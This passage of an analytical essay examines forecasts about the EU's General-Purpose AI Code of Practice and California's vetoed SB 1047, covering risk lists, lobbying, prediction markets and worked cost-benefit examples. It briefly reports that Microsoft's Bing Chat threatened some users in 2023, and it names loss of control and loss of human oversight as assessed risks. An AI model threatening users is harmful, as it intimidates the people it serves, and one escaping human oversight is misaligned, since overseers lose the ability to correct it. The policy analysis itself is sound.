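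Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy brief for the European Policy Centre, suggest that outside assessment may become "the de facto norm" because companies want each new model to differ from the last. This is one of the easier predictions to check, by counting how many new models had an outside evaluation before release. Torchio and Goodger also warn that regulators might learn of a dangerous capability too late, because a company has to give the AI Office its full report only when it releases the model.

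### The list of systemic risks

A company that signs the safety chapter has to assess its models for systemic risks, so much depends on which risks count. The first draft listed six:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over autonomous models;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

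The second draft merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight", which left five mandatory risks. It also listed other risks that companies only had to consider, including major accidents, invasions of privacy and child sexual abuse material.

Torchio and Goodger report strong criticism of this two-tier system, partly on the grounds that it put large-scale discrimination in the optional tier. That criticism does not fit the second draft, which kept illegal discrimination on the mandatory list. The third draft gave the lower tier a weaker title, "other types of risks for potential consideration", and critics accused the drafters of putting corporate interests above human rights.

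CCIA and the position paper both called for fewer mandatory risks, and both singled out manipulation. In the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* (2025), CCIA argued that a company could not reasonably assess "harmful manipulation" by testing a model alone, unless the Code tied that risk to the model's most advanced capabilities. Whether a model manipulates voters, for example, depends partly on the product built around it and who uses that product. The position paper added that the Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems.

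Researchers could check the factual claim behind the objection about testing. Several teams could test the same model for manipulation and compare their results with each other and with what happened once people used the model in a product. If the teams disagreed widely, the industry would have had a strong case for removing manipulation from the list of risks.

Torchio and Goodger wrote that lax rules "will lead to dangerous scenarios for EU citizens", such as criminals or terrorists getting help with cyberattacks or weapons. They also wrote that too broad a definition of systemic risk could burden developers and hold back even low-risk models. They did not estimate either effect, so a drafter could not work out from their brief how long the list should be.

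The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a set process to look for other risks, using evidence such as past incidents and information about similar models. The mandatory list still includes manipulation, which the industry had tried to get removed, but no longer includes discrimination.

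The final text still partly ranks the risks. Every signatory must assess the specified risks, but each company decides whether any other risk from its model counts as systemic. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the text because, in their view, it no longer ranked the risks, but they also urged the AI Office to add discrimination to the specified risks in a later revision.

### Performance indicators and copyright

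The second draft was twice as long as the first, and much of the new detail consisted of key performance indicators, which were measures of whether a company was keeping its commitments. One indicator called for companies to repeat all their tests for the highest tier of risk every six months, and half of their tests for lower tiers. Another called for companies to give outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a request.

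Caroli, who generally supported the Code, thought some of the new detail went too far. She called one suggestion about staffing "laudable" but "very intrusive", and doubted that smaller companies could follow it. She also pointed out that companies would now have to review their safety frameworks, which describe how they manage systemic risks, every six months. The first draft had required a review every year, and the Act specifies no interval.

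The chairs dropped all the indicators from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and said there that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. They told participants not to expect indicators in the final text. The final chapter returned to a yearly review of the safety framework, or an earlier one if a company has reason to think its framework is no longer adequate.

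Removing the indicators made the Code less rigid but also made predictions about it harder to score. Someone who expected the Code to make companies test their models more often could have used the six-monthly indicator as a resolution criterion. Other indicators would have been less useful, such as the percentage of commitments for which a company had written procedures. A company could have scored 100 percent on that one without making its models any safer.

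On copyright, the first draft required companies that collect training data with web crawlers to obey robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may not take from a website. Companies also had to take reasonable measures to keep their crawlers away from pirate sites. The second draft also committed companies to letting copyright holders lodge complaints, which the first draft had only encouraged, and to using best efforts to stop models from reproducing works in their training data. Small and medium-sized companies did not have to offer the complaints procedure.

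CCIA considered any measure beyond existing copyright law to be outside the scope of the Act. After the third draft, it predicted that a proposed EU process for setting opt-out standards could lead to "permanent regional standard fragmentation", meaning that Europe might end up with its own technical method for refusing the use of a work. Copyright holders complained that the final text still gave companies too much leeway.

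Torchio and Goodger sided with the copyright holders. They objected that the final rules largely concern data gathered by crawling the web, although companies also train models on what people post on the companies' own platforms and on data from connected devices. They thought the measures were unlikely to substantially change how large technology companies collect data. The training-data summaries that the Act requires might help to test this consequence forecast, if they are detailed enough to compare signatories with companies that did not sign.

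### Forecasts inside the Code

The safety chapter itself requires signatories to make forecasts. Each signatory must define tiers of systemic risk and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and joint estimates with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

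This resembles the "trajectory analysis" Newsom wanted, except that the companies produce it and update it while the rules are in force. Both forecast what AI will be able to do, not what the rules will change.

The chairs wrote the safety chapter for the approximately 5 to 15 providers they expected it to cover, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025). They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover much more than the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. The numbers of providers and models are not directly comparable, since one company can make many models.

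Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar prediction about California's thresholds and treated it as a reason to reject SB 1047. The chairs instead urged the Commission to adjust the EU threshold or let companies contest their classification quickly. Such a forecast could support either conclusion, depending partly on how easily officials could correct the rule later.

The chairs called their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", but they predicted it would succeed only if the Commission did much more. They wanted regular reviews of the chapter, a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, and an expansion of the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also complained that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow frontier developments and think through the implications for its work, and proposed a foresight unit of technical experts to do this.

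### Predictions about the Code as a whole

The industry's broadest warnings were also its vaguest. In *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) said the draft Code "threatens to hinder innovation and investments in AI". It was particularly worried about industrial uses of AI. But the Code applies to companies that make general-purpose models, so a factory that uses one would be affected indirectly, for example if the supplier raised its prices or withheld a product. BDI did not say which effect it expected or how large it would be.

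In July 2025, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code went too far and predicted that it "will throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models". Meta refused to sign. Kent Walker of Google warned that the Code risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", but announced that Google would sign. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) quotes both.

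Walker's position was consistent. Google had to comply with the Act whether or not it signed the Code, so it could expect the rules to slow AI down and still find the Code the easiest way to meet them. His signature is therefore weak evidence about whether the Code is harmful. Kaplan's "will" is a stronger claim than Walker's "risks", but he gave no date, and "throttle" could mean anything from a short delay to the withdrawal of every advanced model.

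Other business leaders wanted the Act itself postponed. On 30 June, 33 European start-up founders and investors called the Code "incomplete" and wrote that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". Three days later, the chief executives of 46 leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's duties for general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems, citing the complexity of the rules and the damage to Europe's competitiveness. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) describes both letters.

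The Commission published the final text ten days after the founders complained that the Code was unfinished, which resolved most of their complaint. The chief executives' argument about competitiveness did not depend on when the Code was published. Supporting it required an estimate of how much business Europe would lose under the rules and how much of that loss a two-year pause would prevent.

Caroli and Uuk predicted that further delay would itself "deter investment and innovation" and penalise companies that had prepared in good faith. They also thought a company that refused to sign would harm itself by weakening regulators' trust in it. Neither was a neutral observer. Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety and had taken part in the drafting, and Caroli had worked on the Act. They gave no more evidence that delay would deter investment than the chief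 executives gave for the effect of the rules.

Their best argument was that many of the companies with the most advanced models had already published safety frameworks, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of those companies, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched the industry's best practices. If so, the safety chapter would add little to these companies' spending, and Kaplan's prediction looks exaggerated.

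The same argument counts against some of the supporters' hopes. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would "likely shift frontier AI companies' practices toward safer ones". The closer those practices already were to the Code, the less it could change them. The Code could still matter by stopping companies from abandoning their safeguards later, or by making the less careful ones catch up. These effects would be visible only by looking at each company separately, since an average would hide them.

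The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule, without the pause the chief executives had sought. According to Torchio and Goodger, the AI Office did announce a one-year grace period for signatories that released new models after 2 August 2025, and a more lenient approach to fines. The concession was probably smaller than it sounds, because Caroli and Uuk already expected no fines for anyone until August 2026.

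### What the safety chapter would cost

The chairs acknowledged in the second draft that many ways of assessing risk involve "significant workload and costs", and encouraged companies to share tests and infrastructure, but they did not estimate the costs. BDI called the reporting and compliance burdens "highly demanding and costly", also without giving a figure.

The second draft contained one measure that could have supported a cost estimate. When testing for the most severe risks, companies would have had to work about as hard at drawing out a model's full capabilities as they did in their leading research projects unrelated to safety. The cost would therefore have depended on how much each company already spent on getting the best out of its models, so a single average for all providers would have been misleading.

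An estimate of the cost of following the final chapter would have to include staff time, computation for testing, outside evaluators, security and any delay to a release. It would then have to subtract what the company would spend without the Code, since the Act already requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks. For a company with an established safety programme, the difference could be small, or even negative if signing spares it from proving compliance in some other way. A newcomer might have to build most of the programme from nothing, but much of that expense would result from the Act rather than the Code.

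### Who signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the European developers Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral AI. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had signed the July letter asking for a two-year pause.

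Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta still had not signed. The AI Act binds Meta even though it hasn't signed the Code, so if Meta withholds a model from Europe, the Act or another European law is a more likely cause than the Code.

CCIA predicted in March 2025 that going beyond the Act would put signatories at a disadvantage and undermine the Code's purpose. It was criticising the third draft, and the companies signed a later text. The number of signatures therefore does not refute the prediction, because nobody can know how many companies would have signed the third draft.

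## Would better forecasts have mattered? The case for and the case against

The people who predicted what SB 1047 or the Code would do mostly had something to gain or lose, and hardly any of them gave a probability. Good, neutral forecasts with probabilities could have helped if Newsom and the Code's drafters were mainly unsure of the facts. But such forecasts might not have changed either decision if the decision-makers were responding to donors, party colleagues or their own priorities.

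### The case that forecasts would have changed the outcomes

Nine days after the veto, Kohler and Klaus argued in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024) that supporters and opponents of SB 1047 mostly wanted the same things, innovation and safety, but differed on "the likelihood and imminence of various harms". Forecasts are meant to address such differences. Kohler and Klaus asked opponents of regulation to state how severe, likely and imminent they expected AI harms to be, and supporters to state how far they were prepared to burden or curtail model development. The second request is partly about values, because a forecast can't determine how much innovation supporters should be willing to give up.

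Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested in KQED's *California Blinks* that uncertainty about the bill's effects may have led to the veto. He said he could not perfectly predict how SB 1047 would have affected the AI industry, and thought that many people in Sacramento couldn't either. After hearing so many companies warn of a chilling effect, they may have concluded that "the safer step is just vetoing". If Kousser is right, a credible estimate that few companies would leave could have removed the main reason for caution.

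Kousser was guessing at other people's motives, and caution could equally have favoured signing. Someone unsure whether a bill will prevent a catastrophe might think it safer to sign it. If officials saw the veto as the careful choice, they had either heard more about the economic danger than about the risk of catastrophe or cared more about it.

Newsom complained in his veto message that the bill lacked an empirical analysis, and no neutral body had produced one. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill was going through the legislature, so he apparently had no chance to supply the analysis before Newsom objected to its absence. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had judged the bill's requirements "not onerous", but that judgment was not a cost estimate.

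One outside prediction contradicted the warnings that AI companies would leave California. Emerald Expert Briefings' *California’s AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024), a short subscriber analysis dated 18 September, judged it "unlikely that AI firms will be driven out of the state" if the bill became law. A governor who read it could not have known whether "unlikely" meant 5 percent or 40 percent.

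Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasting for decades, offered an explanation for this kind of vagueness at a conference session described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026). He noted that a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 percent chance, and that well-known experts have little to gain from being more precise. "The best they can do is tie," he said, and they lose status if they are wrong. The experts who wrote to Newsom were mostly eminent, so numerical forecasts may have had to come from someone else.

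Three weeks before the veto, the Center for AI Safety announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user enters a question about the future, the program searches for news and opinion articles, summarises the facts, weighs the reasons for and against the event, corrects for negativity and sensationalism in the news, and gives a probability. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported that it was about as accurate as a crowd of human forecasters. They hoped it would give policymakers impartial probabilities and act as a "neutral intelligent third party" in debates between people with extreme positions.

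Phan and colleagues used SB 1047 as one of their examples. They suggested that a bot could tell people reading news about the bill how likely it was to be signed into law. This would have been of some use to an investor or a lobbyist, but not to Newsom, who had to decide whether to sign it. He needed forecasts of what would happen if he signed and if he didn't. A user could have typed in both questions, but the bot had no way to reject invalid questions, so it would have answered regardless. Phan and colleagues also warned that forecasting can lead people to neglect improbable disasters, which the bill was mainly meant to prevent.

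The Center for AI Safety's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was a sponsor of SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill, would therefore have been unlikely to accept the center's forecasting bot as a neutral source, however accurate it was.

*AI tools for strategic awareness*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes three kinds of tool that near-term AI might make possible and that might come closer to filling the gap. With "ambient superforecasting", anyone could look up a probability as easily as they search the web, and get an answer as good as one from a superforecaster, a person whose forecasts have been among the most accurate in tournaments. "Scenario planning on tap" would let people explore the likely results of different courses of action. Automated analysis of public information would make it obvious when someone was acting in their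 own interest.

Scenario planning fits a governor's problem best, because it starts from the options he has. The automated analysis could also have helped. It might have shown a legislator within minutes that the Encina study had not estimated how many jobs would be lost.

A reader of Forethought's article who had experience with scenario planning objected that most of the value comes from getting the relevant people to think about the future together. If a machine does the thinking, officials may lose the skill and accept whatever short list of options it gives them. This objection is partly persuasive for SB 1047. If Wiener's staff, the governor's staff and Andreessen Horowitz had spent an afternoon agreeing on what would count as "companies leaving", they might have learned more than they would have from a forecast expressed as a percentage. But people can hold these discussions and use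 forecasts too.

Forecasts had more chances to influence the text in Brussels, because the chairs were willing to change a clause when respondents explained how it would backfire. A forecaster could have helped them without settling whether Europe should regulate AI, for example by estimating how many staff a company would need to repeat its tests every six months and how many additional dangerous models those tests would catch.

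### The forecasts that existed in 2024

Forecasters were mostly interested in whether SB 1047 would pass. The forecasting site Metaculus and a real-money prediction market both asked only whether it would become law by the end of September 2024. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price can be read as a probability. According to Struct, a site that displays trading data, 519 people took part in the market and the trading volume reached $554,000.

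At one point before the decision, bettors in *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, put the chance of a veto at 77 percent, a signature at 17 percent, and the bill becoming law unsigned at 6 percent.

Several smaller Manifold markets did cover the bill's effects. Traders gave a 12 percent chance that, if the bill passed, at least two AI organisations would significantly shift their operations out of California and give SB 1047 as the reason. They gave a 21 percent chance that Greg Tanaka, who had said he would take his company out of the state if the bill passed, would do so.

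The 12 percent is the closest thing to a public probability for the opponents' central claim. Forecasting a law's effect requires estimating the probability of an event both with and without the law. Here the probability without the bill is close to zero, because a company can't blame a law that doesn't exist, so the whole 12 percent can count as the bill's effect. But companies can misstate their reasons. One moving to Texas for lower taxes might blame the bill, and one moving because of the bill might not mention it.

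Other markets concerned who would have to comply:

- Manifold traders gave a 55 percent chance that the bill, if passed, would apply to the models of more than ten organisations in 2029. Only 13 people traded, and one of them thought the right figure was about 80 percent.
- A Manifold market with six traders gave a 45 percent chance that, before 2029, the bill would apply to an open model from anyone other than six leading companies.
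- A third Manifold market, with 36 traders, gave a 53 percent chance that the threshold of 10^26 operations would rise before 2030.

These questions bear on Andreessen Horowitz's prediction that the bill would soon cover many start-ups, but play-money bets by six or 13 people are a poor substitute for a study. The traders also had little reason to research the answers. The first two markets would be void if Newsom vetoed the bill, and the third would be void if the bill did not pass. With the chance of a veto at 77 percent, a trader who took the time to count AI developers would most likely have earned nothing.

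The question about the threshold became harder to interpret when Wiener amended the bill. One trader pointed out that a covered model now had to cost over $100 million as well as exceed 10^26 operations, and asked how this affected the question. Another expected the dollar minimum to raise the effective threshold before 2030 even if the legal text stayed the same. The market would then resolve "no" even though the law had become less strict.

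Only one of these markets compared the world with the bill to the world without it. Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law? Will Meta open source Llama 4 (or equivalent)* combined two questions into four possible answers:

| | Llama 4 is open source | Llama 4 is not open source |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 4% | 4% |
| SB 1047 does not become law | 71% | 21% |

Dividing each figure in the first column by the total for its row gives two conditional forecasts:

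P(open, if the bill becomes law) = 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 50 percent

P(open, if it does not) = 71 ÷ (71 + 21) = 77 percent

The traders' prices therefore implied that SB 1047 would make Meta 27 percentage points less likely to release its next model openly. This is a consequence forecast of the damage to open models that Li and Lofgren feared, and the predicted effect is large.

The estimate isn't reliable, though. If the figures in the top row had been 5 and 3 percent, the estimated effect would have shrunk to 15 points, and few traders bother to correct a price that is off by one point. The prices are also undated. They imply an 8 percent chance of the bill becoming law, well below the 23 percent in the other market, so they may come from a time when most traders had stopped thinking about that possibility. The market also counted a model as open only under a licence such as MIT, Apache or GPL,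 so a model that anyone could download under Meta's own terms might not have counted.

The market with the most careful resolution criteria, Manifold's *Will any large company leave California because of AI regulations?*, was still trading after the veto. Traders gave a 7 percent chance that a large company would leave completely, 8 percent that one would move employees, 10 percent that one would move only the training or running of its models, and 75 percent that none of these would happen. The criteria defined a large company, set a deadline of the end of 2025, and required that the company or a journalist in contact with it name AI regulation as the cause. If someone had opened two versions of this market in July 2024, one conditional on a signature and the other on a veto, Newsom could have had a rough estimate of how much the bill would change the chance of companies leaving.

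People trying to predict the veto of SB 1047 reasoned mostly about politics. In a discussion titled *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, they weighed his 15 percent veto rate, his friendliness towards technology companies, and Pelosi's influence. Forecasters still prefer questions like this. In 2026, Good Judgment Open asked whether a court would block California's narrower 2025 law, SB 53, by 10 October, which is easier to settle than whether the law makes anyone safer.

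### The case that interests and values decided

If people could predict the veto without estimating what the bill would do, the governor may not have based his decision on the bill's effects. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* argues that Newsom had presidential ambitions and did not want to alienate powerful people in Silicon Valley. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) adds that much of the industry opposed the bill because it did not want to be liable for harm its models caused. Such a company has no reason to change its mind when a forecaster shows that the bill would benefit the public.

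The industry spent a lot on lobbying. CalMatters (2024) calculated that companies, unions and other organisations spent nearly $168 million to influence California's policymakers between July and September 2024, a record for one quarter. Google alone spent more than $10.7 million. Another CalMatters article (2024) reported that this was nearly 90 times its spending in the same months of 2023, and that the company gave elected officials $107,500 in campaign money on a single day in September.

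These sums are weak evidence about SB 1047. Google gave $9.75 million of the total to two associations that campaigned against bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. That leaves about $1 million for everything else, including its opposition to SB 1047. The amount it spent on SB 1047 isn't public, because California does not require employers of lobbyists to report spending by bill. The Los Angeles Times found that Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of the year on SB 1047 and dozens of other matters. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring, according to KQED.

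Personal access may have mattered more than money. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist, and that Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor close to Newsom and Pelosi, was said to have lobbied hard against the bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that Conway was among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. Marc Benioff, who interviewed Newsom at Dreamforce, is the godfather of the governor's oldest child.

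None of this shows what anyone said to Newsom about the bill, or whether they persuaded him. Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and in Anthropic, which cautiously favoured it, so his investments alone don't explain his position. The bill's supporters also lobbied the governor, with help from Hollywood celebrities and Elon Musk.

Members of Congress added pressure from within Newsom's own party. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a news report reposted on a blog, says that Lofgren wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas and personally urged other legislators to reject the bill before a key vote. SiliconANGLE (2024) lists Representative Ro Khanna and San Francisco Mayor London Breed among the other Democrats who opposed it. Breed warned of damage to the city's economy.

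Pelosi may have opposed the bill for a reason unrelated to AI. Wiener hoped to succeed her in Congress and expected to face her daughter, and according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, many people saw her intervention as an attempt to weaken him. A forecast of the bill's effects would not have changed that motive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers considered lobbying and the opposition of California's members of Congress key factors in the veto. But the same pressure had not stopped the Assembly from passing the bill by three to one.

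Newsom's national ambitions are harder to interpret. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, thought anyone considering a run for president would be afraid to anger technology donors. But Transformer cited polling in which voters said they would hold Newsom responsible for a future AI catastrophe, and Kousser told KQED that a politician of Newsom's stature has to think about how people will judge him in five or ten years. The risk of blame gives an ambitious governor a selfish reason to want an accurate forecast.

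Concern about the state budget also combines an interest with a prediction. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry that causes the largest swings in California's income tax revenue. Newsom had an interest in protecting that revenue, but whether the bill threatened it was a question of fact. If he had trusted an estimate that SB 1047 would cost the state almost nothing in tax, that interest would have given him no reason to veto the bill, though he might still have worried about losing a donor or a friend.

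Newsom has not always sided with the technology industry. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children, although the technology trade groups NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. After vetoing SB 1047, he convened an expert group, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to write those recommendations into law. He later also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessment of AI systems' safety, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

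The history of SB 53 fits either explanation of the veto. The Carnegie Endowment traces that law to the independent experts' report, which suggests that Newsom acted once he had the analysis he wanted. But the Center for AI Safety calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, and a governor who doesn't want to annoy the industry would also find a weaker law easier to sign. Telling the two explanations apart would require a case in which expert analysis supported a law as demanding as SB 1047.

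In Europe, the American government also applied pressure. Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and in April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code. The Commission published the Code in July anyway. Any effect this pressure had was on the wording of particular clauses, where it is hard to distinguish from the effect of the companies' comments.

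The companies got mixed results from the workshops that critics called privileged access. The performance indicators disappeared, but manipulation stayed on the list of risks and outside evaluation did not become optional. The workshops also informed the chairs, since the companies knew better than anyone how long a test takes. A neutral forecaster might have made the chairs less dependent on the companies for that information.

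### Why accurate forecasts may go unused

Some people who forecast for a living are pessimistic about their own product. They argue that governments and companies have been able to buy well-calibrated forecasts for years and mostly haven't bothered, so making forecasts cheaper or more accurate will change little. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.)

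They give several reasons. Powerful people don't want a public record of their mistakes. A forecaster's good average over hundreds of questions does little to reassure someone making a single large decision. Forecasters also usually predict whether something will happen, while officials have to decide what to do. By the time a forecast arrives, the official has already decided which considerations matter, and the forecast is often about something else.

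The forecasts about SB 1047 fit this last complaint well. The largest markets forecast what Newsom would do, which he didn't need to learn from a market. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, proposed at the conference described by Harvard Kennedy School that researchers start with the questions policymakers care about and ask how forecasting can help answer them. If Karger is right, the neglect of past forecasts is partly the forecasters' fault, and it doesn't show that a governor would ignore a forecast he had asked for.

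### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can show when a forecast would change a decision and when it wouldn't. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 billion. A law would make the catastrophe somewhat less likely, at some cost to the economy. The law is worth signing if

reduction in risk × loss > cost

Supporters expect the law to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points at a cost of $0.1 billion. The expected benefit is 2 percent of $100 billion, or $2 billion, so they would sign. Opponents expect a reduction of only 0.1 percentage points at a cost of $5 billion. Their expected benefit is $0.1 billion, so they would veto.

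A neutral group then forecasts a reduction in risk of 0.5 percentage points at a cost of $0.3 billion. The benefit is $0.5 billion, more than the cost, so signing is worthwhile on this forecast. The break-even point, where the benefit equals the cost, is a reduction of $0.3 billion divided by $100 billion, or 0.3 percentage points. A governor who accepts the cost estimate therefore only needs to know whether the reduction is more than 0.3 points.

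Now suppose the governor gives each dollar of cost three times the weight of a dollar of avoided loss. He might do so because the costs would fall on California while most of the loss would fall elsewhere, because the costs would come during his term, or because he cares more about the companies that would pay them. He then counts the cost as $0.9 billion against a benefit of $0.5 billion and vetoes the bill. He would break even at 0.9 points.

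What the neutral forecast changes depends on the governor's weights and on whom he believed before:

| Weight on cost | If he believed supporters | If he believed opponents | After the neutral forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign ($2 billion against $0.1 billion) | Veto ($0.1 billion against $5 billion) | Sign ($0.5 billion against $0.3 billion) |
| 3 | Sign ($2 billion against $0.3 billion) | Veto ($0.1 billion against $15 billion) | Veto ($0.5 billion against $0.9 billion) |

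The forecast changes two of the four decisions. A governor with equal weights who had believed the opponents now signs, and one with triple weights who had believed the supporters now vetoes. Because of that veto, supporters of a law can't assume that better forecasting would help them.

The governor who believed the opponents and weights costs three times as heavily as avoided losses would not sign on this forecast. He would sign if the neutral group put the reduction in risk above 0.9 points, or the cost below about $0.17 billion. If the forecast stays the same, he would sign only if he changed his weights to count a dollar of cost as worth less than about $1.67 of avoided loss.

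By the same calculation, someone who believes the supporters' figures should sign the bill unless they weight costs more than 20 times as heavily as losses, and someone who believes the opponents' figures should veto it unless they weight costs less than a fiftieth as heavily as losses. Nearly everyone must fall between those extremes, where the decision depends on whose figures they believe. If the real factual disagreement over SB 1047 was anywhere near this wide, a trusted forecast could have mattered a great deal, even to a governor who was fond of the technology industry.

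The example leaves out any motive that doesn't depend on the law's effects. If signing would anger a donor whatever the law did, the governor has a reason not to sign that no estimate of risk or compliance cost will weaken, though a large enough forecast benefit could still outweigh it. Newsom never said how large a reduction in risk would have justified SB 1047, or how much damage to the industry he would have accepted for it. If he had named those figures before the bill reached his desk, forecasters would have known what to estimate, and everyone else could have checked whether he kept to them.

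## The case for laws that depend less on forecasts

Newsom and the Code's drafters had few usable forecasts, and better ones might still have been wrong. Lawmakers could allow for this by passing laws that do little damage if the predictions behind them fail. For instance, a state might make AI companies publish what they know about their models' dangers before it decides whether to restrict any model.

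California took roughly this course after the veto. In June 2025, the experts Newsom had appointed delivered their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). They argued that lawmakers need not wait to observe a harm before acting, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence. But companies held much of the evidence about AI. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects once in use.

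The report contains part of the "trajectory analysis" that Newsom had found missing. It notes that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and that OpenAI expected its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats. Yet some experts thought societal-scale harm could come within months, while others thought it was decades away. Bommasani and colleagues left this disagreement open and took it as a reason to recommend rules that would produce more evidence, such as disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluations of models.

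### What a cautious law saves and what it costs

The earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, illustrates how such a law can reduce the need for a forecast. In that example, a strict law against a $100 billion catastrophe brought a net benefit of $1.9 billion if its supporters were right and a net loss of $4.9 billion if its opponents were. The example can also include a disclosure law that costs little and prevents little. If the supporters are right, this law reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points at a cost of $20 million. If the opponents are right, it reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points at a cost of $100 million.

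| | If supporters are right | If opponents are right |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure law | +$0.28 billion | −$0.09 billion |
| Strict law | +$1.9 billion | −$4.9 billion |

If p is the probability that the supporters are right, the expected values in billions of dollars are:

disclosure law = 0.28p − 0.09(1 − p)

strict law = 1.9p − 4.9(1 − p)

The disclosure law is better than no law when p is above about 24 percent, and the strict law is better than the disclosure law only when p is above about 75 percent. A governor who knows only that p is between those figures can choose the disclosure law without a more precise forecast.

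If the supporters are right, the state gives up $1.62 billion of benefit by choosing disclosure over the strict law. It can recover some of this only if the disclosures reveal the danger early enough for the legislature to pass the strict law before the catastrophe. Anyone who calls the disclosure law the safe choice is therefore predicting that the evidence will arrive in time.

### How much evidence should come first

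The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts led by Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". According to the passage Bommasani and colleagues quote, rules based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible".

Many opponents of SB 1047 wanted evidence of risk before new regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several versions of this view. Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that regulators should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The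 Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further, arguing that estimates of the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful because there are no past data to check them against.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no forecaster could have given Newsom a sound estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Their objection is weaker against forecasts of how many companies will leave a state, because companies have responded to new laws many times before.

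Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards making AI look safe, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A good record can also mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Tobacco companies spent years asking for more research before governments acted on smoking.

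The tobacco comparison explains why an industry might call for more evidence even when it has enough, but it doesn't show that everyone who calls for more evidence is wrong. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 authors of a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy, including Li, had commercial interests that the article did not disclose. Its authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming any. The undisclosed interests are a reason to read the article with care, but critics still need to answer its argument.

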